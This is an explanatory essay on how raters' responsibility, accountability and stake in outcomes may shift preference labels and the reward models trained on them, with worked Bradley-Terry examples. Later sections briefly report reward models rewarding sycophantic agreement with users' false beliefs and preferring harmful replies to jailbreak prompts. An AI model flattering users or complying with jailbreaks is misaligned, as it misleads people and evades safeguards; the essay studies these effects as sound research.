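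*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a shift of this kind. The researchers showed 290 people in the United Kingdom sets of 16 words, some of them meant to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone, while others had help from GPT-4 outputs calibrated to be right 70% of the time. Compared with working alone, a plain recommendation lowered people's criterion by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity.

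Another group received no recommendation but could explore the evidence and the uncertainty about it. Their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. They were the slowest group, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, while people given a plain recommendation were the fastest at 28.9 seconds. Knowing more about the task helped people tell the cases apart but had no effect on their criterion, so more expert raters would not necessarily apply a steadier standard.

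The criterion measured people's readiness to say that a theme was present, whatever the AI had recommended, so this shift does not show that they deferred to the AI. When the AI reported no theme, a person with a lower criterion would have been more likely to contradict it. If the same shift occurs with chatbot replies, the wording of the question could determine whether raters approve more or fewer of them. A rater who needs less evidence to say yes would approve more replies if asked whether each one is safe, and fewer if asked whether each one contains a fault.

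### Which choices are easier to criticise

People need a reason to object to a reply, and it is easier to find one against some choices than others. Kramer, Maimaran and Simonson (2012), in *Asymmetric option effects on ease of choice criticism and defense*, compared conventional options, which fit prevailing norms or which most people choose, with unconventional ones. They paired a guaranteed sum of money with a gamble, a middling product with one that had extreme features, and a practical purchase with an indulgence, such as school supplies with a foot massage.

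One might expect an option that is easy to criticise to be equally hard to defend. In the first study, 49 students rated either how easily they could criticise another student's choice or how easily they could answer criticism of their own, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Option chosen | Ease of criticising another's choice | Ease of defending one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Certain sum | 4.04 | 7.23 |
| Gamble | 6.05 | 5.74 |
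| Middling product | 4.17 | 7.34 |
| Extreme product | 5.89 | 6.89 |
| Practical purchase | 3.44 | 7.12 |
| Indulgence | 5.82 | 6.75 |

Unconventional choices were about two points easier to criticise in every case. They were only slightly harder to defend, except for the gamble, and the differences for the extreme product and the indulgence were not significant. In a second study, 116 students estimated how easily *another* student could criticise or defend a choice, and the pattern was much the same. The asymmetry therefore did not arise only because critics were judging strangers and defenders were judging themselves.

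The third study, with 195 people from a national online pool, showed where the difference came from. Participants wrote their best argument for or against each choice, and the researchers sorted the arguments into appeals to norms ("You should only buy things that are necessary") and appeals to personal taste or circumstances ("I'm not a gambler"). In one problem, people chose between $30 for certain and a 10% chance of $750. Critics of the gamble made 59 appeals to norms and 32 to taste. Critics of the certain $30 had few norms to draw on and made 19 appeals to norms and 56 to taste. Another 16 people could not or would not criticise it. Defenders relied on taste for both options, making 75 such arguments for the gamble and 77 for the certain $30.

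Kramer and colleagues attribute this to what each side knows. A person defending her own choice can mention sore feet or a cupboard already full of school supplies. Her critic doesn't know about either and relies on general rules. In a fourth study, 55 students judged how easily someone could criticise another student's choices, and half of them first listed three reasons the student might have had. The indulgence scored 7.28 for ease of criticism among those who didn't list reasons and 5.96 among those who did. The practical purchase scored 4.70 and 4.77, respectively.

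For the cough, the cautious reply is probably the conventional choice, although this is an assumption because these studies did not cover medical advice. "See a doctor" follows a familiar rule, and a critic of the direct reply can say that a chatbot should not reassure someone it cannot examine. A critic of the cautious reply has fewer arguments, perhaps only that it is unhelpful. The woman with the cough can defend the direct reply by saying that she has no fever and that her colds always linger. A hired outsider doesn't know these facts, so even when he chooses the reply himself, he can give a supervisor mostly the same arguments a critic could.

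The final study tested whether thinking about criticism or defence would change what people chose. Before making three choices, some of the 141 students rated how easily they could defend each option, some rated how easily they could criticise another student for choosing it, and the rest simply chose. The figures below give the share who picked the conventional option:

| Conventional option | Simply chose | Considered defence first | Considered criticism first |
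|---|---|---|---|
| Certain sum | 72% | 51% | 77% |
| Middling product | 70% | 49% | 81% |
| Practical purchase | 65% | 43% | 69% |

Considering how to defend a choice made people less likely to pick the conventional option, by about 21 percentage points each time. They seem to have realised they could justify the unusual option almost as easily. Considering criticism made people slightly more likely to pick the conventional option, but none of those increases was significant. Kramer and colleagues suggest that most people were already choosing it, which left little room for a rise. Each group also had fewer than 50 people, too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

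### Expecting to give reasons

Nobody in that study had to face a critic. Research on people who do expect to answer for their choices mostly suggests that they prefer conventional options. Kramer and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Itamar Simonson in which people who had to give reasons before choosing tended to pick options that were easier to justify and less open to criticism. They also cite work by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1994), who found that choosing in public made people more likely to prefer conventional, lower-risk options.

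The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Someone who only imagines defending her choice may think of several good reasons and feel free to follow her taste, while someone who will have to give her reasons to another person must also guess whether that person will accept them. A labeller told to "pick the reply you could justify" might think only of her own reasons, but if she knows that a manager will read them, she also has to consider the manager's standards.

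People who have to justify a judgment may play safe without thinking carefully. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to justify an opinion encourages effortful, self-critical thought only when people know about the requirement before they form the opinion and don't know the audience's views. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for reasons. People who already know what the audience thinks can simply agree with it, while people who learn that they must justify a decision only after committing to it tend to look for arguments that support it.

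In the cough example, this implies that a labeller would read both replies most carefully if she knew from the start that she would have to explain her reasoning to a doctor whose opinions she didn't know. If the company's guidelines already favour sending people to a doctor, she could satisfy a reviewer by picking the cautious reply without reading either one closely. If she is asked for an explanation only after choosing, she would probably defend whichever reply she picked. Participants in *Aligning to Illusions* also wrote their justifications after choosing. An evaluator is less likely to do this because she has no earlier selection to protect, but once she has submitted a score, a demand for reasons could make her defend that score.

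Outside labellers usually choose for someone else while an employer watches, and these two conditions may have opposite effects. In *The role of anticipated regret in choosing for others* (2021), Kumano, Hamilton and Bahrami varied them separately by having participants make risky choices for themselves or for a partner, with the partner either watching or not. Participants attended less to possible regret when choosing for the partner than for themselves, and they chose more conservatively when watched. If labelling works the same way, an unsupervised labeller might prefer riskier advice about a stranger's cough than the stranger would, and supervision could offset this effect.

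### Letting someone else decide

People who dislike being responsible for a choice can sometimes let someone else make it. Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions* (2017), found that people were more willing to do this when the choice was hard. They told 366 students to either pick a free set of earphones or let the experimenter pick for them. When the options were earbuds and over-the-head headphones, 11% let the experimenter decide, compared with 28% when the options were two similar pairs of earbuds.

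In one of their experiments, they asked 296 students to imagine that they had injured their necks in a car accident and had to decide whether to have surgery. Half read about the treatments in plain language and half in medical jargon, and everyone could either choose or ask the doctor to choose. Of those who read plain language, 20% asked the doctor, compared with 38% of those who read jargon. Confusion does not seem to explain this, because the gap was wider (14% against 38%) among students who answered every question about the scenario correctly.

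In an experiment with 815 people choosing a new physician, 44% delegated the choice when each candidate had a different advantage and 29% when one was better on both of the attributes that mattered most. Laziness may also explain this difference, since a hard choice takes more effort. If people were only saving effort, they should have delegated less when the decision was more important, but making it binding for a year did not change how often they delegated.

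People were also looking for more than expertise. Participants choosing between two foreign films were more likely to consult a friend who had seen both, but a hard choice also made them more likely to consult a friend who had seen neither (54%, compared with 30% for an easy choice).

Steffel and Williams think that people delegate to avoid regret, meaning the feeling that a bad outcome was their own fault. Disappointment requires only a bad outcome. In their data, anticipated regret directly predicted delegation, but anticipated disappointment did not. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the researchers did not vary regret, but measured it with a questionnaire after people had said whether they wanted to delegate.

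A labeller comparing the two cough replies usually can't pass the pair to a colleague, but she can leave the medical judgement to a doctor by choosing the cautious reply. That would appeal most when the replies seem close and she fears getting it wrong, and it might appeal to outsiders more than to request owners. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments by Steffel, Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham in which people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when they were making it for someone else. This could be consistent with the finding that people worry less about regret when they choose for a partner, because people may feel less regret over another person's loss but more fear that the person will blame them.

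### Approving an AI's selection

An evaluator has not delegated the selection, because it was never hers to make. She may still feel that whoever made it is partly responsible. Steffel and Williams measured this feeling in a pilot study with 196 people, who imagined disliking an ice cream that they had either chosen or let the server choose. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 when they had chosen and 4.52 when the server had. Their rating of the server's responsibility rose from 1.69 to 3.27. Delegating therefore made people feel less responsible, but they still held themselves more responsible than the server.

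It is uncertain how far this applies to an AI's selection, because the server was a person and customers had asked for her help. *With great power, comes great responsibility* (World Economic Forum, 2016), by the researchers who studied choosing for others, reports that people cared whether a delegate had the authority to take responsibility. They delegated less when they would remain officially responsible for the outcome, and they avoided handing decisions to people of lower status because they expected to be blamed anyway. A chatbot cannot be disciplined or sued for a bad reply, so an evaluator whose name is on the approval might feel no relief from responsibility. An anonymous rater might assume that the company is responsible and feel much more relief.

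A person can accept an AI's suggestion uncritically and still feel entirely responsible for her answer. She may approve a wrong suggestion because she trusts the system, because correcting it takes effort or because she cannot see the error. Neither Beck and colleagues nor Benk and Miller asked participants how responsible they felt. In the ice cream study, participants reported how responsible they would feel but did not judge whether a selection was good. Whether people feel less responsible when they approve an AI's selection therefore remains a separate question from whether that feeling makes them more lenient.

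### Opposing predictions for the cough

If evaluators tend to accept what they are given, a rater who sees only one reply will usually approve it, whether it is cautious or direct, so the labels will not favour either style in itself. In the emissions task, people approved rule-based errors at a high rate, and in the résumé experiment, their choices followed the AI's picks. Both results fit this prediction, which is strongest for raters who lack medical knowledge or who must write an explanation whenever they object.

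From the studies of criticism, we would instead expect evaluators to judge the direct reply more harshly, because they can easily cite a norm against it. This is more likely when their instructions are to look for faults, or when they are already sceptical of AI. It is less likely if they first consider why somebody might have chosen the direct reply, for example because the person asking had already described mild symptoms.

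Choosers who fear criticism should lean towards the cautious reply. Research on public choice and on giving reasons supports this, and the delegation experiments suggest that people find it more attractive to leave the matter to a doctor when the decision is difficult. Choosers who think mainly about their own reasons could lean towards the direct reply. This prediction rests on one small study of money, barbecue grills and shopping vouchers, in which students considered how to defend each option. It also applies better to the person who made the request than to a hired labeller, who has no symptoms of his own to cite. A supervised outsider will probably prefer the cautious reply.

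People could therefore be either more lenient or stricter when evaluating a reply than when choosing one. A supervised outsider might reject the direct reply when he has to choose, but approve it when a system has already selected it and he sees no definite error. A woman with a lingering cough might choose the direct reply for herself, but mark it down as an evaluator when it is given to a stranger.

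## How a stake in the result changes preference labels

A rater has a stake in a label if the label will affect how an AI system behaves, or if she wanted the answer herself. These are two components of responsibility described earlier, affecting what happens next and owning the request. Either could change her label even when she chooses freely between two replies and nobody asks her to justify it.

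Most of the evidence again comes from other tasks. The experiments on training an AI used a bargaining game, and a large comparison of request owners with outsiders used web searches. One study of raters' beliefs collected preference labels, but for videos of a simulated car. *Aligning to Illusions* reports one figure on labels for chatbot replies.

### Training an AI to make fair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that unfair offers make them angry enough to punish the proposer at their own expense.

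*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the game to test whether people behave differently when they believe an AI will learn from them. In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

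People in the training group rejected more of the unfair offers (p = 0.01), which the researchers defined as $1 to $3, but about as many of the fair ones. The paper charts the rejection rates without giving percentages, but its test statistics imply that the groups differed by about 0.36 standard deviations on unfair offers. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

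These participants may have acted out of self-interest, since they expected to meet the AI again with more money at stake and could have earned more by teaching it to make better offers. A second experiment, with 339 recruits, therefore added a group who were told that only other participants would face the AI they trained. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations on the same calculation. The difference between the two training groups was close to zero, so expecting to meet the AI again seems to have had little additional effect.

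Even people who would never face the AI they trained might have made it fair because they expected other participants to do the same for them. *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, an article from WashU's data science institute, TRIADS, describes another version of the study in which no participant would face the trained AI. The results were very similar, which makes this explanation less likely.

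Acting fairly cost participants little in these experiments. They received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn and nothing otherwise, or just over half a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues accept that people might be less generous if they had more to lose. This limitation matters less for preference labels, because a labeller usually gives up no money by picking one reply over another.

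### Lasting changes and their motives

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis. People again pushed the AI towards fairness whether or not they could benefit from it. The researchers also tried removing the webcam picture in case it had made people feel watched, but people still gave up money, according to *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a newspaper report reprinted by Government Technology.

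Participants played again two or three days later. This time the researchers told them that their responses would not train an AI, but those who had trained one in the first session still played as they had before. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a new habit, although the first session had lasted only about five minutes. People might also have remembered their earlier decisions and wanted to be consistent. If labelling has a similar effect, someone who spends a morning training a chatbot may not return to her ordinary preferences when she uses one for herself that afternoon.

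The experiments do not show why people changed their behavior. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool told the university that people might not have been thinking about the AI's future. Being told about the training might just have strengthened their natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this in three experiments. They told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to offers, which either they or other participants would make in a later session. A selfish person who expected to make those offers should accept everything, because she would earn more immediately and the AI would learn to accept low offers from her later.

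Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers concluded that people relied more on intuition than on deliberate calculation when training the AI. The result is evidence against a selfish strategy, but it is weaker evidence for intuition, because someone who thought carefully and decided that an AI should refuse unfair offers would have behaved the same way.

### From bargaining to labelling

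Rejecting an offer is only loosely comparable to rating text. The responder in the ultimatum game is a party to the deal, so a low offer takes something from her, and rejecting it punishes the proposer. A labeller reading an unhelpful reply to a stranger has no such grievance. She may have less reason to react strongly, but she also gives up less by acting on whatever principle she holds.

The game also has an obvious standard of fairness, an equal split, but there is no equally simple standard for choosing between the two replies about the cough. A labeller who wants to improve the chatbot might choose the cautious reply because she wants it to protect people, or the direct reply because she is tired of chatbots that avoid questions. The bargaining experiments suggest that thinking about training could change her choice, but they cannot show which reply would be chosen more often.

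The control group also did not know about any training, whereas paid labellers generally do. The experiments are therefore more like a comparison of two groups of chatbot users than of two groups of employees. A woman who sees two replies about her cough might pick the direct one because it answers her question. If a message told her that her choice would train a chatbot used by millions, she might think of people with more serious symptoms and pick the cautious one.

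The second label isn't necessarily better, even though she gave it more conscientiously. Treiman gave the newspaper the example of self-driving cars. People who knew they were training one might drive with unusual care, but in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that never ran them could be more dangerous. Similarly, a chatbot trained on what people think everyone should hear may be less useful to the people who ask it questions.

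### Advising and acting

People may also judge an AI differently when it will act for them than when it will only advise them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people to compare three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. For each of six new tasks, including apologising to someone, donating to charity and screening job candidates, participants then said which adviser they would consult, if any, and which they would let act for them.

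Participants declined all three advisers in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38% of the choices about acting, a difference of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.8 to 32.2). These are shares of choices averaged across participants, so they do not mean that 38% of people refused to let an AI act. Both questions covered the same six tasks, so differences between tasks cannot explain the result.

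Participants refused to let an AI act about as often for personal messages (37%) as for decisions affecting other people (40%). They were therefore reluctant to hand over control even when the consequences would fall mainly on themselves and someone they knew. However, all the tasks were hypothetical, and participants did not see what the advisers would say or do.

People's preferences between advisers also changed in the study. When they read the advice on the original dilemmas, 40% of their choices went to an adviser that argued from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured, and 31% went to one that matched both their values and the decision. For the new tasks, the balance between these two advisers moved 12.9 percentage points towards the one that matched both.

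Most of this shift was already present when people considered only consulting an adviser about the new tasks. When the AI would act, they showed no clear preference between a challenging AI and an obedient one. These results therefore don't establish that people want a challenging adviser but an obedient agent. The move from reading actual advice to imagining future advice could explain the shift just as well.

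None of these choices was a preference label, but the high rate of refusals is relevant to how labels are collected. A labeller who would not want an AI to act on either of two replies can show this by giving each a low score, but not by choosing between them. Greater consequences could therefore lower her scores without changing her choices.

### What the rater expects the model to do

A rater who thinks of her label as a lesson for an AI also has to guess what the AI will do with it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that labels depend partly on this guess. Their main example is a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road far from the cliff. Suppose a rater watches one clip of each journey, and the car drives perfectly in both.

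The cliff road is better if the trained car will drive as well as the one in the clip, but the longer road is better if it will drive less steadily or make mistakes later in the journey. Two raters could agree about what happened in the clip and how much time and safety matter, and still give opposite labels because they disagree about how well the trained car will drive.

Standard reward modelling assumes that the rater judges only what happened in the clips. An alternative, known as the regret-based model, assumes that she judges how good each action would be if the car behaved perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace the assumption of perfection with whatever the rater believes about the car. In simplified form, their model is:

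P(a preferred to b) = σ(α × [A(a) − A(b)])

Here A(a) is the total "advantage" of the actions in clip a, or how much better they are than what the car would usually do from the same position. The number α controls how reliably the rater picks the clip with the higher advantage. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but its scores also depend on how she expects the car to behave.

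Suppose the short road gains one point in saved time if the car stays on it, a fall loses nine points, and the long road is worth zero. A rater who believes the car has a 1% chance of falling expects the short road to be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90 points. With α set to 1, she prefers it with probability σ(0.90), or about 0.71. If she sees the same clips but believes the chance is 20%, she expects the short road to be worth 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 9 = −1 point, and the probability falls to about 0.27.

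Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff, and compared preference labels based on different assumptions about how often it would move at random. When the agent moved without errors, labels that correctly assumed this gave it an average return of 7.92, while labels that assumed half its moves would be random gave it 3.47. When half its moves were random, the correct assumption again gave the better return (−7.36, against −8.45 for labels that assumed no errors). But when 10% of its moves were random, the correct assumption gave a return of only 1.47, against 3.11 for labels that assumed no errors.

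They also tested the theory on people, who labelled 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Every video showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more careful. Before labelling, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Of the 259 people who took part, 146 passed the attention checks, and the final analysis used 46 from each group.

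People who had seen the crash preferred careful driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident in, so the results may not apply to the uncertain judgements that responsibility seems most likely to affect.

This evidence is more relevant than the bargaining games because it comes directly from preference labels for an AI system's behaviour. People's written comments showed less confidence in the car's abilities, as the theory requires. However, the crash video could also have made them more anxious about driving in general, which could have produced the same labels.

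The theory suggests another reason a rater might choose the cautious answer about the cough. She might think the direct reply is excellent because it lists the right warning signs, but still choose the cautious one if she expects the trained chatbot to copy the direct reply's confident tone and leave out the warnings. Someone who only wants advice about her own cough doesn't need to predict what the chatbot will learn. Reward model training would treat the rater's label as a judgement of the reply she read, although the label partly reflects her expectations about the chatbot's future replies.

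### Judging answers to one's own request

The request owner has the other kind of stake. She knows what she meant, what she has already tried and what she would do with an answer. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) measured how much this matters for web searches. The researchers asked a large pool of paid assessors to look through their own Google histories and submit searches they had made for personal reasons, and collected 23,530 searches over 19 weeks.

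The researchers then showed assessors a search with two lists of ten results side by side and asked which list they would prefer if they had made the search. Each search went to its owner and five randomly chosen outsiders. The screen did not show whether a search was the assessor's own, so owners could recognise their searches only from memory.

In five experiments, the researchers constructed the lists so that one should be better on average, because Google's own ranking is usually better than an altered version of it. An assessor scored +1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse list. Owners had higher average scores in all five experiments, but only by 0.003 to 0.049. A difference of 0.049 would arise if about five more people in every hundred chose the better list instead of expressing no preference.

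Small differences can still affect the cost of an evaluation. The number of assessors needed to detect an improvement is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the average score. If outsiders average 0.10 and owners average 0.14, owners can detect the same improvement with about half as many assessments. Chouldechova and Mease calculated the minimum numbers for their own experiments:

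| Difference between the better and worse lists | Owners needed | Outsiders needed | Was the owner–outsider difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results 12–20 instead of 42–50, below the same first result | 19 | 24 | Yes |
| Google's top ten, or the same list with two higher results swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 | Yes |
| Google's top ten, or a list with results 11 and 12 moved near the top | 60 | 60 | No |
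| A list of lower-ranked results, or the same list with result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | No |
| Google's top ten for a long search, or the results with its third word removed | 24 | 43 | Yes |

Owners might have recognised results from their original search, especially when the better list was Google's original top ten. The first experiment largely avoided this problem because both lists replaced every result after the first with results from further down the ranking. Owners still did significantly better, so familiarity with the original list is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

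A sixth experiment tested a real change to Google's search algorithm. Outsiders judged the change fairly negatively, while owners were close to neutral, a significant difference. Data from live searches had also been much closer to neutral than the outsiders' judgements. Chouldechova and Mease could not reveal the details of the change or the live data, so readers cannot check this comparison. If it is right, outsiders' judgements could have led Google to reject a change that its users did not mind.

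Some earlier research did not find that ownership mattered. Chouldechova and Mease cite a study by Ellen Voorhees in which search systems compared much the same whether they were judged by the people who wrote the search topics or by other assessors. They also cite a study in which owners agreed more closely with outside experts than with outsiders who lacked expertise, so subject knowledge may account for some of the owners' advantage.

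The design does not separate knowing a search's purpose from caring about the answer. Owners judged results for searches they had already made, so many may no longer have needed the information. They also didn't know which searches the researchers considered theirs, and everyone received the same instructions. The experiments are therefore better evidence that owners understand their requests than that feeling responsible changes their judgments.

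Someone who understands a request may also not know whether an answer is correct. The woman with the cough knows that she has no fever and that she wanted to avoid an unnecessary appointment, so she can tell better than a stranger which reply addresses her situation. But she may be no better at judging whether the medical advice is sound, and she may be more easily won over by a sycophantic reply. That risk is greater with a chatbot than with a list of search results.

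However, chatbot replies can depend on far more personal context than the search results in these experiments. Chouldechova and Mease deliberately left out personalised results and predicted that personalisation would widen the gap between owners and outsiders. An outsider could find it hard to judge a reply that uses details from a long conversation, or from a chatbot's saved information about a user, without having the same information. The search experiments may therefore underestimate the owner's advantage in such conversations.

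### The 56.1% agreement rate

Wu's experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* seems at first to compare how outsiders and the people who wrote the requests judge chatbot replies. The existing labels in Anthropic's dataset came from the crowdworkers who wrote the requests, while Wu's participants judged other people's conversations. The two groups' choices matched 56.1% of the time.

Low agreement does not require any difference in what the two groups prefer. Suppose one reply in each pair is better, and every rater in both groups independently picks it 67.5% of the time. Two raters will agree if both pick the better reply or both pick the worse one:

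0.675² + 0.325² ≈ 0.56

Owners and outsiders with identical tastes would therefore produce almost exactly Wu's figure if their labels were this noisy. The small repeat-labelling study described earlier suggests that this much noise is plausible.

Wu compares the 56.1% with the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Both figures measure agreement between outsiders and the people who wrote the requests, so whether a rater wrote the request cannot explain the gap of about seven points. The researchers may have read more carefully or known Anthropic's criteria better, and the two checks may have used pairs of different difficulty. Anthropic's check was also small, with a margin of error of about five points either way.

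The original crowdworkers and Wu's participants differed in many ways besides ownership. They came from different labour pools, worked several years apart and followed different instructions. The crowdworkers' choices determined how their conversations continued, while Wu's participants had to write justifications for half of their choices. Some of the crowdworkers may also not have wanted the answers.

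We can't attribute any of the disagreement to ownership without knowing how often a second group of outsiders would agree with Wu's participants on the same pairs, and how often the request writers would agree with their own earlier labels. If both rates were also around 56%, the labels would be too noisy to show a difference between the groups. If both were around 75%, owners and outsiders would probably want different things from a reply, but we would still have to rule out the differences in instructions and recruitment as the cause.

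## How shifted labels change the reward model

Even if responsibility changes people's labels, it may not change the reward model trained on them. Some framing effects cancel out during training, while others become part of the learned scores. We can tell them apart using the algebra of the Bradley-Terry model, which applies to any preference labels. Nobody has measured how much responsibility shifts labels on AI outputs, so the examples below use invented shifts. Most of the relevant experiments used AI outputs, but none varied responsibility.

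### Shifts that cancel

Suppose that feeling responsible makes a rater more generous to every reply, adding the same amount, c, to each score. When she compares replies a and b, the difference between them is:

(r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b)

The c cancels out, so she chooses each reply as often as before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that pairwise labels determine scores only up to an added constant, so the reward model learns the same difference between the replies. The value of c can also vary between raters or requests, as long as it is the same for both replies in a comparison.

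When a person scores only one reply, there is no second score to cancel out a shift in the first. Suppose the two replies about the cough both deserve a 5, and evaluators give them a 5, but people who chose a reply themselves give it a 5.5. If choosers supply 80% of the direct reply's scores and 20% of the cautious reply's, the averages will be 5.4 and 5.1. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model fitted to such scores by least squares learns the average for each reply. The model would therefore score the direct reply 0.3 points higher, although the two are equally good. If choosers supplied the same share of scores for each reply, the averages would be equal.

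This problem is limited in practice because, according to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise labels and keeps single scores as supplementary data. But some developers turn scores into pairs by matching a highly rated reply with a poorly rated one. If people in different roles gave the two scores, the extra half point would no longer cancel out.

Approval buttons have a similar weakness, because a general rise in scores can push a mediocre reply over a rater's threshold for approval. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the choice of raters can greatly affect judgements of this kind. In one dataset, people rated how harmful various prompts were on a 100-point scale, and the more consistent half gave scores 13.19 points higher on average. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, these people rated prompts rather than AI outputs,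 and the groups differed in consistency rather than responsibility.

### Shifts that the reward model learns

Responsibility could instead change how much a rater cares about a particular feature, such as caution. Let f(a) be the amount of caution in reply a, and w the extra weight she gives it. The difference between the replies becomes:

[r(a) + w f(a)] − [r(b) + w f(b)] = r(a) − r(b) + w(f(a) − f(b))

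The extra term is zero if the two replies are equally cautious. Otherwise it pushes labels towards the more cautious reply across the dataset, and the reward model can reproduce this pattern by giving cautious replies higher scores. The labels don't show that the extra weight came from the rater's role. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses the same form to simulate biased labels, adding a bias to the true weights of 20 features.

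*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that, unlike ordinary ones, shows how much weight it gives each feature. It scores replies on a written list of features and fits a coefficient to each feature. Its labels came from Google's AI model Gemma, which was told to follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. That constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted coefficient for sycophancy was positive. No human raters produced these labels, but the result shows that a reward model trained on preference labels can reward something the labeler's instructions discourage.

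Shapira and colleagues analysed how human labels could have the same effect on a reward model when a user states a false belief. Only comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects him can change the gap between their scores. They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30–40% of these prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the correct ones.

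They conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also label the replies. That would fit this pattern, since labelers would give more weight to agreement when the request is their own. They did not test the conjecture by comparing prompt writers with outside labelers.

### Mixing two kinds of label

Suppose the direct reply about the cough scores 0.4 points higher than the cautious one, so raters prefer it with probability σ(0.4) = 0.60. A change in responsibility then adds 0.6 to the weight on caution, and the cautious reply has one more unit of caution than the direct one. The difference becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the probability that raters prefer the direct reply falls to 0.45.

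A developer who combines equal numbers of both kinds of label will find that the direct reply wins about 52% of the time. The reward model will then learn a difference of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10:

| Labels used for training | Probability that the direct reply wins | Learned lead of the direct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Without the shift | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| With the shift | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Equal mixture | 0.52 | 0.10 |

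The learned difference matches neither group's preference, because one group prefers the direct reply more strongly than the model predicts and the other prefers the cautious reply. It also depends on the mix of labels. If two-thirds of the labels were shifted, the replies would be almost exactly tied, and a larger share would put the cautious reply ahead. A developer could therefore reverse the ranking by recruiting more raters of one kind, even if no rater's preferences changed.

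The combined labels would look the same if they all came from one group with a slight preference for the direct reply. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, reports a proof that it is impossible to identify the different types of annotator from pairwise preferences alone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar compromise using real labels on AI replies. They trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, another on its harmlessness labels and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. Labelers followed different instructions for the two sets, which probably has a much larger effect than a difference in responsibility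 would.

Their theory also shows that comparisons can misrepresent the average interests of a mixed group, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers but not how much is at stake for them. If most people with a cough are healthy, they may slightly prefer the direct reply, while a few seriously ill people would benefit greatly from the cautious one. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would favour the direct reply even if the cautious one did more good overall.

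Real reward models may not learn the small difference in the example. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar score differences whether annotators agreed or disagreed about a pair. A model trained on the mixed labels might therefore score one cough reply much higher than the other, even though neither group's labels justify such a large difference.

### Why more labels do not remove the shift

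Collecting more labels reduces random error but does not remove the shift. If raters label independently, the standard error of the share preferring the direct reply is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of labels. With the equal mixture, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for 100 labels and 0.5 points for 10,000. As the number of labels grows, the estimate approaches 52% rather than the 60% that raters would have given without the shift, so a developer who wanted the 60% figure would become more confident in the wrong estimate.

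According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the usual justification for the Bradley-Terry model treats differences between annotators as random deviations drawn from a standard logistic distribution. These deviations average zero, so they favour neither reply. A role that makes many raters more cautious moves the average away from zero, so the assumption no longer holds.

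*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same argument about labellers working under stress. The overall probability moves by the share of labels affected times the size of their shift. In the cough example, half of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, so the overall figure falls by about 7.5 points, however many labels there are.

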